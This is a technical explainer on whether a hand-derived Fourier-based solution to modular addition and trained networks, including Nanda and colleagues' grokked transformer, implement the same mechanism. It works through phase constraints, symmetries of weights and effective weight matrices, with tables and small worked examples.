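# When a hand-derived solution and a trained transformer count as the same mechanism: weights, frequencies, activations, outputs and ablation

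## The task, the two networks and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining the numbers inside it. Modular addition has become one of its standard test cases. The task is small enough that a person can write down a full set of network weights that solves it, and researchers can train networks on it and analyze them in detail. They can then compare the hand-derived solution with the trained ones. Whether these work the same way depends on how "the same way" is defined, and researchers have used several definitions.

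### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. It adds a and b and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours. It ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). For p = 5, the whole task fits in a small table.

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
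|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A network receives a and b and outputs one score, or logit, for each of the p candidate answers c. Its prediction is the candidate with the highest logit. Researchers usually train on some of the table's p² cells and test on the others, which only makes sense because the table follows a rule. Gromov (2023) points out in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that there are p^(p²) ways to fill such a table (about 3 × 10¹⁷ for p = 5). Most are random, so training on some cells would not help a network predict the rest.

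Networks trained on part of the table often show grokking, in which accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% early, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw this climb after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Waves on the numbers 0 to p − 1

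Both the hand-derived solution and the published account of the trained one use waves, so a little Fourier analysis is unavoidable. Take any list of p numbers, v[0] to v[p − 1], with p odd. One can always write it as its average m plus a sum of cosines:

v[j] = m + Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2.

The integer k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave makes as j runs once through the list. The amplitude rₖ gives the strength of that wave, and the phase φₖ gives its sideways shift. The discrete Fourier transform is the procedure that finds them. For each k it multiplies the list by a cosine and by a sine of that frequency and adds up the products:

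Aₖ = (2/p) Σⱼ v[j] cos(2πkj/p), Bₖ = (2/p) Σⱼ v[j] sin(2πkj/p).

Then rₖ = √(Aₖ² + Bₖ²), and the phase follows from the ratio of Aₖ and Bₖ. No information is lost, since the average, the (p − 1)/2 amplitudes and the (p − 1)/2 phases add up to the original count of p numbers. The frequencies stop at (p − 1)/2 because cosines at k and p − k take the same values at whole numbers. For p = 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies.

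A network has these lists whenever its inputs are one-hot. A one-hot vector encodes the number a as p entries, all zero except for a 1 in position a. A neuron multiplies each entry by a weight and sums the results, so the one-hot vector selects the weight in position a. The neuron's input weights are a list of p numbers, one for each value of a, which can be plotted as a curve. For p = 5, a sinusoidal weight vector of frequency 1 and phase 0 is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). At frequency 2 it is (1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81), the same values in another order. The Fourier transform of either has a single non-zero amplitude, whereas a list of random weights has some energy at every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the transform separately to each neuron's input weights and output weights, and so describes the neuron by a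 frequency, two magnitudes and two phases.

The same transform works in two dimensions. A neuron's activations over all pairs (a, b) form a p × p table, which the transform decomposes into products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

### The network with weights from a formula

The analytic solution is Gromov's. The network has two layers of weights and no bias terms. Its input stacks the one-hot vector for a on top of the one-hot vector for b, which makes 2p entries. Each of its N hidden neurons adds up its weighted inputs to get a preactivation, squares it, and passes the result to the p outputs. That comes to 3Np weights, and a formula supplies every one of them. For a neuron of frequency k:

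- the weight from input value a is cos(2πka/p + φ₁);
- the weight from input value b is cos(2πkb/p + φ₂);
- the weight to candidate answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃).

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂, a condition called the phase constraint. Together the neurons cover all the frequencies, and a wide network has several neurons at each frequency with different phases. Squaring a sum of two cosines produces a cosine in a + b among other terms, and the phase constraint makes the contributions from that cosine add up at the right answer.

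This network's weights come from a formula rather than training. Gromov also trained networks of the same shape from random weights, and these are fairly direct to compare with the formula network because each formula weight has a counterpart, whereas the transformer is harder to compare.

### The trained transformer

A transformer is the type of network used in current language models. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer transformer on p = 113. Its input is a sequence of three tokens: a, b and an equals sign.

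1. An embedding matrix assigns each number a learned vector of 128 entries. The same matrix serves a and b. The network adds a second learned vector to mark the position in the sequence.
2. Four attention heads move information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head forms a weighted average of (transformed) vectors, and the averaging weights themselves depend on a and b. The network adds the results to the vector already at the equals sign.
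3. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, takes that vector into 512 neurons. Each applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.
4. An output matrix maps the 512 activations back to 128 entries, and an unembedding matrix maps those to 113 logits.

The network can be simplified in two ways. On average, only 0.1% to 0.4% of the attention from the equals sign goes to itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. Removing the shortcut that carries the vector around the MLP doesn't change accuracy, so one can ignore it and multiply the last two matrices into a single 113 × 512 neuron-logit map, which has the same role as the output weights in Gromov's network.

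Training used 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) and ran for 40,000 passes with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero.

Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network computes its answer by rotation. Write w = 2πk/113 for some frequency k. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles by means of the identities

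cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally the neuron-logit map computes, for each candidate c,

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This is largest when c = a + b (mod 113). The last step needs no further nonlinearity, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the matrix can store. For example, on a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. The angles add to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1, so adding angles also handles the wrap-around.

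One frequency is in principle enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a very small margin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the correct answer is 13, but 12 and 14 also score highly. At other frequencies, the wrong answers that score almost as high are further from the correct one. With k = 14 and p = 113, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the correct answer. The main network of Nanda and colleagues adds five waves, at k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These key frequencies carry nearly all the energy in the later parts of the network.

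The paper supports the claim with measurements of weights and activations and with ablations, which remove parts of the network to measure what changes. This has become the standard account. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents trigonometric identities as the algorithm that analysis recovers from grokked networks.

### What a comparison has to cross

The two networks do not have the same parts and differ in at least four ways, although cosines at matching frequencies appear in both descriptions.

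The first difference is in how the networks represent the input. In Gromov's network, each neuron has its own list of p weights for a, so it can have any frequency independently of the other neurons. In the transformer, all neurons use the same learned table of vectors.

The networks also differ in how they handle the inputs a and b. Gromov's network has separate weights for the two inputs, so each neuron has two free phases. The network from He and colleagues uses the same weights for both, which forces φ₁ = φ₂ and turns the phase constraint into φ₃ = 2φ₁. The transformer shares its embedding matrix but can still distinguish the inputs by position. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) includes an in-between design, MLP-Concat, which shares the embedding but concatenates the two vectors, so that the next layer can apply different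 weights to each.

Attention has no counterpart in the analytic solution at all, and it matters because it can multiply. Suppose a head gives a share A of its attention to a and 1 − A to b, and copies the vectors v(a) and v(b). In the trained transformer A is close to ½ + s(a) − s(b), where s is a wave of a single frequency. The head's output is then

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (s(a) − s(b))(v(a) − v(b)).

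Expanding the last product gives terms like s(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b, which are the kind of products used in the angle-addition identities. If attention is constant at A = ½, only the plain sum remains. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads form such products, each at one frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the embeddings. The network uses five key frequencies, so the MLP seems to do a good part of the multiplying.

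The fourth difference is the nonlinearity. Squaring gives an exact product term, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², whereas with ReLU many neurons together have to approximate the product. Still, Gromov reports that the formula weights also work with ReLU, although the network then needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy.

Several published networks lie between the two extremes, and they are useful because they change fewer things at once.

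| Network | Input | Weights for a and b | Attention | Nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov, analytic | one-hot | separate | none | square |
| He and colleagues, main experiments | one-hot | shared | none | ReLU |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, MLP-Concat | learned embedding | separate after the embedding | none | ReLU |
| Zhong and colleagues, Model A | learned embedding | shared | constant | ReLU |
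| Nanda and colleagues | learned embedding | shared, plus position vectors | learned | ReLU |

The moduli also differ (113 for the transformer, 59 for Model A and 23 for the main experiments of He and colleagues), so frequency 14 is a different wave in each network. The training conditions differ too, since the transformer grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation, while Gromov's networks grokked without any.

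### When are two mechanisms the same?

Computer science has a familiar version of the problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) mentions breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before going further out. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled machine code will differ a good deal, but both programs perform breadth-first search. The programs are therefore different if we compare their machine code and the same if we compare their methods, and both answers are correct.

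Neural networks raise the same difficulty, except that nobody wrote the high-level description beforehand. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two claims. Strong universality is the claim that all models with similar training develop the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a part of the network that does one identifiable job. Weak universality is the claim that the models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Two networks can easily meet only the weak claim.

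The dispute is a live one for modular addition. Zhong and colleagues sorted trained networks into two algorithms, which they named the Clock and the Pizza, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later concluded, partly from the very same saved models, that the two are one. Every criterion of sameness fixes which differences count and which to ignore, so "the same mechanism" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a criterion. The literature offers six:

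- Weights: the numbers in the two networks agree, after allowing for changes, such as reordering the neurons, that leave the outputs as they were.
- Frequencies: the two networks use the same waves, or at least a similar number of them.
- Shape of the activations: the preactivations of all neurons that share a frequency form the same geometric figure across the p² inputs.
- Outputs: the networks give the same answers or, more strictly, the same logits.
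- Response to ablation: removing corresponding parts does corresponding damage, and a formula's values can stand in for a component's activations without loss of performance.
- Abstract algorithm: one high-level recipe describes both networks and leaves the details of implementation open.

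## The analytic solution, worked through

All six criteria compare a trained network with the same reference, Gromov's formula. The derivation shows which details the formula needs to work and which are arbitrary. A comparison should not penalize a trained network for differing from the formula in the arbitrary ones.

### One neuron

Write w = 2πk/p for a neuron of frequency k. The neuron receives one cosine from each input, so its preactivation is

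h = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

A neuron with a preactivation of this form, one cosine in a plus one cosine in b at the same frequency, is a simple neuron. Abbreviate the two angles as A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂. Squaring gives

h² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B
= 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B), which equals cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), is the only one that depends on the sum a + b. It comes from the cross term 2 cos A cos B. Without the square, the network would have a wave in a and a wave in b but no term that combines them.

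The network then multiplies h² by the output weight for candidate c, which is cos(wc + φ₃). Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so the five terms become nine waves. The useful one is

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

This should peak at c = a + b, and it does so if the phases drop out. Gromov therefore imposes the phase constraint φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The same choice leaves a phase in every other wave:

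| Wave in | Size | Leftover phase |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | ½ | none |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2b − c | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| c alone | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

The largest wave depends only on c and is unwanted, so a single neuron computes the answer poorly. Its output weights are fixed and its activation, a square, is never negative, so it always raises the same candidates and lowers the same others, and the inputs only change by how much. The phase constraint ties that amount to the right answer. The activation contains cos(w(a + b) + φ₃), which is the same wave as the output weights, cos(wc + φ₃), with a + b in place of c. This term is largest when a + b lies at a peak of the neuron's output weights.

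### Adding up the neurons

For N neurons with random phases, the useful waves have no phase, so their sum grows in proportion to N. The unwanted waves have random phases and partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √N. Gromov argues that one can neglect everything except the useful term if the layer is wide enough.

Take p = 7 with inputs 3 and 5. The correct answer is 1, since 8 leaves remainder 1. There are three frequencies, and the useful term, leaving out the factor ½, contributes cos(2πk(8 − c)/7) at each:

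| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong candidate gets the same three cosines in some order, and they sum to −½. This is because seven arrows spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. One arrow points along the axis and contributes 1, so the other six contribute −1 in total. Those six form three mirror-image pairs with equal cosines, so taking one cosine from each pair gives −½. In general, the correct answer gets (p − 1)/2 and all the others get −½. Gromov sums over k from 0 to p − 1 instead, which gives p for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, so the ranking is the same.

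*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) constructs a network with chosen rather than random phases that is exact at a finite width, needing at most 4p neurons for odd p. For p = 7, one can check this by hand with eight neurons per frequency, 24 in all. If φ₁ rises in steps of 45° from one neuron to the next and φ₂ in steps of 90°, then φ₃ rises in steps of 135°. Each leftover phase in the list above advances in equal steps that go a whole number of times around the circle, so all eight unwanted waves cancel exactly. For inputs 3 and 5, the logits are 12 for candidate 1 and −2 for every other candidate.

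Together, the eight neurons at frequency 1 add 4 to the logit of the correct answer, and 3.66 of that comes from one neuron, with φ₁ = 225° and φ₂ = 90°. Its output weights peak at c = 0.875, closer to 1 than those of any other neuron in the group.

### What the solution needs and what it leaves free

The three sets of weights in a neuron must share a frequency, and the phases must satisfy the constraint. If φ₃ were random too, the useful wave would cancel along with the others. Small errors in φ₃ do little harm. If a neuron's φ₃ is off by δ, and errors in both directions are equally common, the useful signal is multiplied by the average of cos δ, so errors of 30° reduce it by about 13%. The unwanted waves must also cancel across the whole group of neurons.

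The formula shows that these conditions are sufficient. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, shows that some of them are also necessary for certain networks. It applies to quadratic networks that have at least 4(p − 1) neurons and maximise the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest wrong logit. In any such network, each neuron has cosine weights at one frequency and obeys the phase constraint, and every frequency appears at least once. The theorem does not cover networks that get every answer right with a smaller margin.

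Even the cosine shape can be changed to some extent. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) rebuilt Gromov's network for p = 97 and replaced the input cosines with square waves, which jump between +1 and −1, at the same frequency and phase. With 128 neurons and the quadratic activation, accuracy fell only from 99.97% to 98.6%. With ReLU, it rose from 74.8% to 79.7%. A square wave also has some energy at odd multiples of its base frequency, so "one frequency per neuron" means one dominant frequency.

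A good deal is left free:

- **The individual phases.** Only the relation between the three phases of a neuron matters, together with the cancellation across neurons. Two networks can have no phase in common and both be perfect instances of the formula.
- **The number of copies of each frequency.** Suppose that, for p = 7, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have one, two and three sets of neurons, each set with its unwanted waves cancelled. The useful term then gives 6 for the correct answer and between −2.53 and −0.15 for the others. The wrong answers are no longer level, but the correct one still wins.
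- **The order of the neurons.** Gromov gives neuron number k the frequency k, and the frequencies repeat once k passes p. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) restates the solution with an arbitrary assignment of frequencies to neurons. Swaroop likewise found the same results when drawing the frequencies uniformly at random. The 24 neurons of the example above can stand in about 6 × 10²³ different orders, all with identical outputs.

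The formula also extends beyond addition. Because a one-hot input only looks up a weight, storing cos(wa² + φ₁) in position a instead of cos(wa + φ₁) makes the network compute a² + b² (mod p) with 100% accuracy, with the same output weights. Relabelling the outputs to compute (a + b)² reached only about 51% accuracy in Gromov's test, because a square has two roots and the formula can use only one. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one.

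### What width buys, and the case of ReLU

Once the layer has a neuron at every frequency, extra neurons bring no new features, only better cancellation of the unwanted waves. Swaroop measured the effect for p = 97 with random phases, averaging over 40 random draws:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy, quadratic | Accuracy, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
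| 192 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.87% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

Gromov's own evidence for ReLU is only experimental. He plots accuracy against width for several activation functions and states that he has no analytic proof. In that plot, GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, reaches 100% accuracy only at very large width.

Swaroop later proved that the ReLU network's accuracy becomes perfect as the width goes to infinity, because the logit of the correct answer grows faster on average than any other. He also calculated that a single ReLU neuron's contribution to the correct logit has a mean of 0.135 and a variance of 0.232, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.28. For a squaring neuron, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1.06, giving a ratio of 0.49. The ratio for a whole layer grows with the square root of the width, so a ReLU layer should need roughly three times as many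 neurons to reach the same ratio. This is about what the table shows (compare 128 quadratic neurons with 384 ReLU neurons).

The proof is for infinite width and the noise calculation is a heuristic, so neither guarantees perfect accuracy at any particular finite width. Both also describe constructed weights rather than trained ones.

### Trained networks of finite width

The 2026 paper by He and colleagues gives the corresponding account for trained networks. Their main network has 512 ReLU neurons for p = 23, about 46 per frequency, and they trained it on all 529 input pairs. As in the formula, each trained neuron has one dominant frequency and its phases obey the constraint. Because the input weights are shared, each neuron has a single input phase φ and an output phase 2φ.

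To explain how the neurons combine, He and colleagues replace ReLU with the square. Up to a constant, one neuron then adds to the logit of candidate c

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first cosine in the brackets is the signal, and the other two are noise that varies with φ. The paper describes the sum over neurons as majority voting, in which each neuron casts a biased vote and the biases cancel if the neurons are diverse enough.

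Their definition of "diverse enough" has two main parts. Frequency diversification means that every frequency has the same number of neurons. Phase symmetry means that the noise within each frequency sums to zero. Arrows drawn at angle 2φ for each neuron must cancel, and so must arrows drawn at angle 4φ. The neurons must also contribute with equal strength. This is weaker than requiring uniformly random phases, as Gromov does, and three neurons per frequency can meet it exactly, with φ at 0°, 60° and 120°.

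Sharing the weights has a cost, though. The waves in 2a − c and 2b − c have leftover phases φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁, which are zero when the two input phases are equal, so these waves survive however diverse the neurons are. He and colleagues prove that a fully diversified network has the logits

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

multiplied by a common scale. Each bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. An indicator function would have a single peak at the correct answer. This one has two spurious peaks as well, and the paper calls it a flawed indicator function.

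For p = 7 with inputs 3 and 5, the correct answer, 1, gets 2.5. Candidates 6 and 3, which are 2 × 3 and 2 × 5 mod 7, get 0.75, and the other four get −1, so the margin is 1.75. In the same units, the formula with separate phases gives the correct answer 3 and every other candidate −0.5, a margin of 3.5. The prediction is still correct for every pair of inputs. As training increases the weights, the common scale of the logits grows, and the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, gives nearly all the probability to the candidate with the largest logit.

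He and colleagues tested phase symmetry on constructed networks with 128 neurons and all the frequencies, spreading the phases evenly over only part of the circle. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the correct answers. The last column below gives the length of the average arrow at angle 2φ, which follows from the definition of phase symmetry. This length is 0 when that noise cancels completely and 1 when none of it cancels.

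| Range of phases | Loss | Average arrow at 2φ |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| 144° | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.23 |
| 216° | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.16 |
| 288° | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| 360° | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

A range of 288° does worse than one of 216°, which would be odd if only the variety of phases mattered. Ranking the five networks by arrow length gives the right order.

The analysis uses squares, but the network learned with ReLU, so the activation function was swapped after training to check whether the analysis still applies. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to 4.1% with the identity function and 3.6% with the cube, about what guessing would achieve. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|. When the phases are symmetric, the ½x parts cancel across neurons, leaving the ½|x| parts, which, like squares, are the same for x and −x. The results support using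 squares to explain which answer gets the highest logit, although the ReLU network's exact logits will differ from the formula.

The paper also explains why training produces such neurons. With small initial weights, the frequencies within a neuron at first grow independently, each at a rate proportional to the cosine of its phase error 2φ₁ − φ₃. The frequency that starts with the smallest error therefore grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. This derivation assumes the quadratic activation and training on all pairs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar account, but derives the waves from the statistics of the training pairs instead of assuming them. For networks with separate weights for a and b, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports independent, uniformly spread input phases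 whose sum is the output phase, which is Gromov's general form.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a one-neuron network does not always lead to a single frequency. The single-frequency result therefore applies to particular training conditions, and one has to check for the pattern in each trained network.

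## Comparing weights

Comparing weights is the most literal way to ask whether two networks are the same. The answer for modular addition depends on how strict the comparison is, and three standards are worth separating:

- Equal entries: every weight in one network has the same value as the weight in the same position in the other.
- Equality up to symmetry: a change of weights that leaves all outputs as they were turns one network into the other.
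- Shared relations: the values differ, but the weights of both networks satisfy the same equations, such as the phase constraint.

Requiring two networks to have equal weight entries is too strict to be useful, because a network would fail to match a copy of itself with two neurons swapped, even though the swap doesn't change the outputs. The exact values of the weights don't matter much to the outputs either. McCracken and colleagues took a trained network for p = 91 and multiplied every weight of every neuron in one frequency cluster (all the neurons that share a frequency) by a random factor, typically between 0.8 and 1.25. The loss stayed about the same.

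### Changes that leave the outputs alone

| Change | Compensation | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the hidden neurons | Move each neuron's input and output weights together | Any network |
| Multiply a neuron's input weights by c | Multiply its output weights by 1/c² | Quadratic neurons, any c except 0 |
| Multiply a neuron's input weights by c | Multiply its output weights by 1/c | ReLU neurons, c positive |
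| Rotate the residual stream | Undo the rotation in every matrix that takes the stream as input | Transformers without layer normalisation |

The two rescaling rules differ because squaring turns a factor c into c², while ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged. For a quadratic neuron, c can also be −1, which flips the sign of both input cosines. This is the same as adding 180° to both φ₁ and φ₂, so their sum changes by 360° and the phase constraint still holds.

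The residual stream is the vector at each position of a transformer to which the attention heads and the MLP add their results. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, this vector has 128 entries, and every component acts on it through a matrix. If all the matrices that produce the stream are multiplied by a rotation R, and all the matrices that take it as input by the inverse of R, the two cancel and the network's output is unchanged. A single entry of the embedding therefore has no meaning, and comparing two embedding matrices entry by entry is pointless. This network has no layer normalisation, which many transformers use to rescale each vector using the mean and spread of its entries. With layer normalisation, the symmetry would not be exact, because a general rotation changes the mean.

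### Two neurons that share only their relations

Two quadratic neurons of the same frequency can have different phases and still contribute the same useful term, ½ cos(w(a + b − c)). For example, the phases (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) = (0.3, 0.5, 0.8) and (1.1, 2.0, 3.1), in radians, both satisfy the phase constraint φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

Cosine similarity is a common score for comparing two lists of weights. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. For two cosines of the same frequency, it equals the cosine of their phase difference, whatever the frequency and the modulus.

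| Weights | Phase difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| from a | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| from b | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| to c | 2.3 | −0.67 |

Joining the three lists gives a similarity of 0.03, about the same as for two random lists. Rescaling doesn't help, because a positive c leaves the scores unchanged and a negative c only reverses the signs of the first two. These neurons do the same job, although they are unrelated by weight similarity.

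Two whole networks can fail the standard of equality up to symmetry even if both are exact instances of the formula and have identical logits. For example, adding 10° to every φ₁ and φ₃ in the previous section's network of 24 neurons for p = 7 gives a second network that satisfies the constraint. The unwanted waves still cancel, because their leftover phases still advance in equal steps around the circle. For all 49 pairs of inputs, both networks give 12 to the correct answer and −2 to every other candidate. But every φ₁ in the original is a multiple of 45° and none in the new network is, so no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

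Wide networks have the opposite problem because close partners are easy to find. Suppose each of two ReLU networks has 100 neurons at some frequency, with random input phases. For a neuron in one network, the nearest neuron in the other is about 18° away on average, counting both input phases together. At that distance, the cosine similarity of each input list is at least 0.95. A high score after matching may therefore show only that both networks have many neurons of the right form.

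### The phases of trained two-layer networks

A fairer test is whether the trained weights satisfy the formula's relations. Gromov ran this test on two-layer networks of the same shape as his analytic solution. He extracted three phases from each trained neuron and plotted the distribution of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. In every case he found a strong peak at 0, whereas unrelated phases would give a flat distribution.

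Networks trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, have a sharper peak than networks trained with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent still produces the peak, even without regularisation. Gromov gives histograms but no summary number, so the typical error is hard to state, though the derivation showed that small errors do little harm.

Trained networks also reach perfect accuracy at a smaller width than networks built from the formula with random phases. Gromov concludes that the optimizer tunes the phases to cancel the unwanted waves better. His plots of the logit for answer 6, with p = 97, support this. In both networks, the Fourier transform of this logit has a main series of peaks for a + b = 6. Only the network with formula weights also has weak peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, which come from unwanted waves.

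McCracken and colleagues plotted φ₁ against φ₂ for the neurons of one frequency in networks with a learned embedding. In about half the cases, the points formed an evenly spaced grid, much like the hand-chosen phases in the example for p = 7. In the other half, the arrangement looked closer to random, and they don't know what determines which arrangement appears.

The trained weights also contain some noise, which Gromov measured with the inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier components of a neuron's input weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The ratio is 1 if only one component is nonzero, and 1/n if n components have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. During training with AdamW, the average ratio rises sharply around grokking, keeps rising after test accuracy reaches 100%, and levels off below the value for the exact solution.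 More data and longer training narrow the gap. Trained neurons therefore approximate cosines, with small components at other frequencies.

### Effective weights in a transformer

The transformer has no list of weights from a to each neuron, so one has to construct it. The preactivations of the 512 neurons are

W_in [x₌ + Σⱼ Wⱼ (Aⱼ xₐ + (1 − Aⱼ) x_b)] + bias.

Here xₐ and x_b are the vectors for the two inputs (embedding plus position), x₌ is the fixed vector at the equals sign, and Aⱼ is the share of attention that head j gives to a. Head j's value-output matrix, Wⱼ, transforms the averaged vector before the network adds it to the stream. W_in is the MLP's input matrix.

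Suppose attention is constant, with every Aⱼ equal to ½. The whole path from input to neuron is then a chain of matrix multiplications, which collapses into one matrix:

M = ½ W_in (Σⱼ Wⱼ) W_E,

where W_E is the embedding matrix. The sizes are 512 × 128, 128 × 128 and 128 × 113, so M is 512 × 113. Each row holds the 113 effective weights of one neuron, the direct counterpart of a neuron's weights for a one-hot input. The position vectors and the equals sign only add a constant. Nothing has been approximated, and any rotation of the residual stream cancels inside the product. Because the same row serves both a and b, a neuron with a single frequency must have φ₁ = φ₂. A transformer with constant attention is in this respect like the network of He and colleagues, which shares its input weights.

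If attention depends on the input, the collapse fails, because each head then adds a correction to the plain sum. This correction consists of the products of waves in a and b described earlier. M covers only the plain sum, and adding a list of weights for a to a list of weights for b cannot reproduce these products.

The correction can be large for a single head. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the attention share is a sigmoid function of a score that ranges from roughly −5 to 5, so a head may give anything from about 1% to 99% of its attention to a. However, two of the four heads largely cancel each other's corrections. Their attention varies at frequency 42, with cosine coefficients of 0.27 and −0.26, and their value-output matrices have nearly the same effect on the embeddings. When one gives 80% of its attention to a, the other gives about 20%, so their combined output is close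 to the plain sum.

The remaining two heads form products at frequencies 35 and 52. Effective weights should therefore describe the neurons at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 fairly well and those at 35 and 52 less well. This is an inference from the published coefficients, and comparing M with the measured preactivations would test it directly.

McCracken and colleagues fit cosines to the preactivations instead of computing the matrix product. In one-layer networks, including transformers with learned attention, they find that one cosine in a plus one cosine in b fits the vast majority of neurons well. So the input side of a trained transformer can be close to the formula even when the effective weights are not exact. Their definition of a simple neuron also requires the output phase to be the sum of the input phases, which a fit to preactivations cannot test.

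### The neuron-logit map

The output side is easier because the 113 × 512 neuron-logit map involves no attention. Each column lists one neuron's weights to the 113 candidate answers, and the formula requires it to be a cosine in c at that neuron's frequency.

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of this matrix along the answers, then rebuilt the matrix from only ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five key frequencies. The result is very close to the original. The norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.55% of the norm of the matrix. For a random matrix of this size, ten waves out of 113 would account for about 9% of the sum of squares and leave an error of roughly 95% of the norm.

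In most neurons, the activations and output weights also share a frequency, as in the formula. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the activations. Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency and examined each group's output weights. The 44 neurons at frequency 14, for instance, have output weights with non-negligible components only at frequency 14, and the other groups follow the same pattern.

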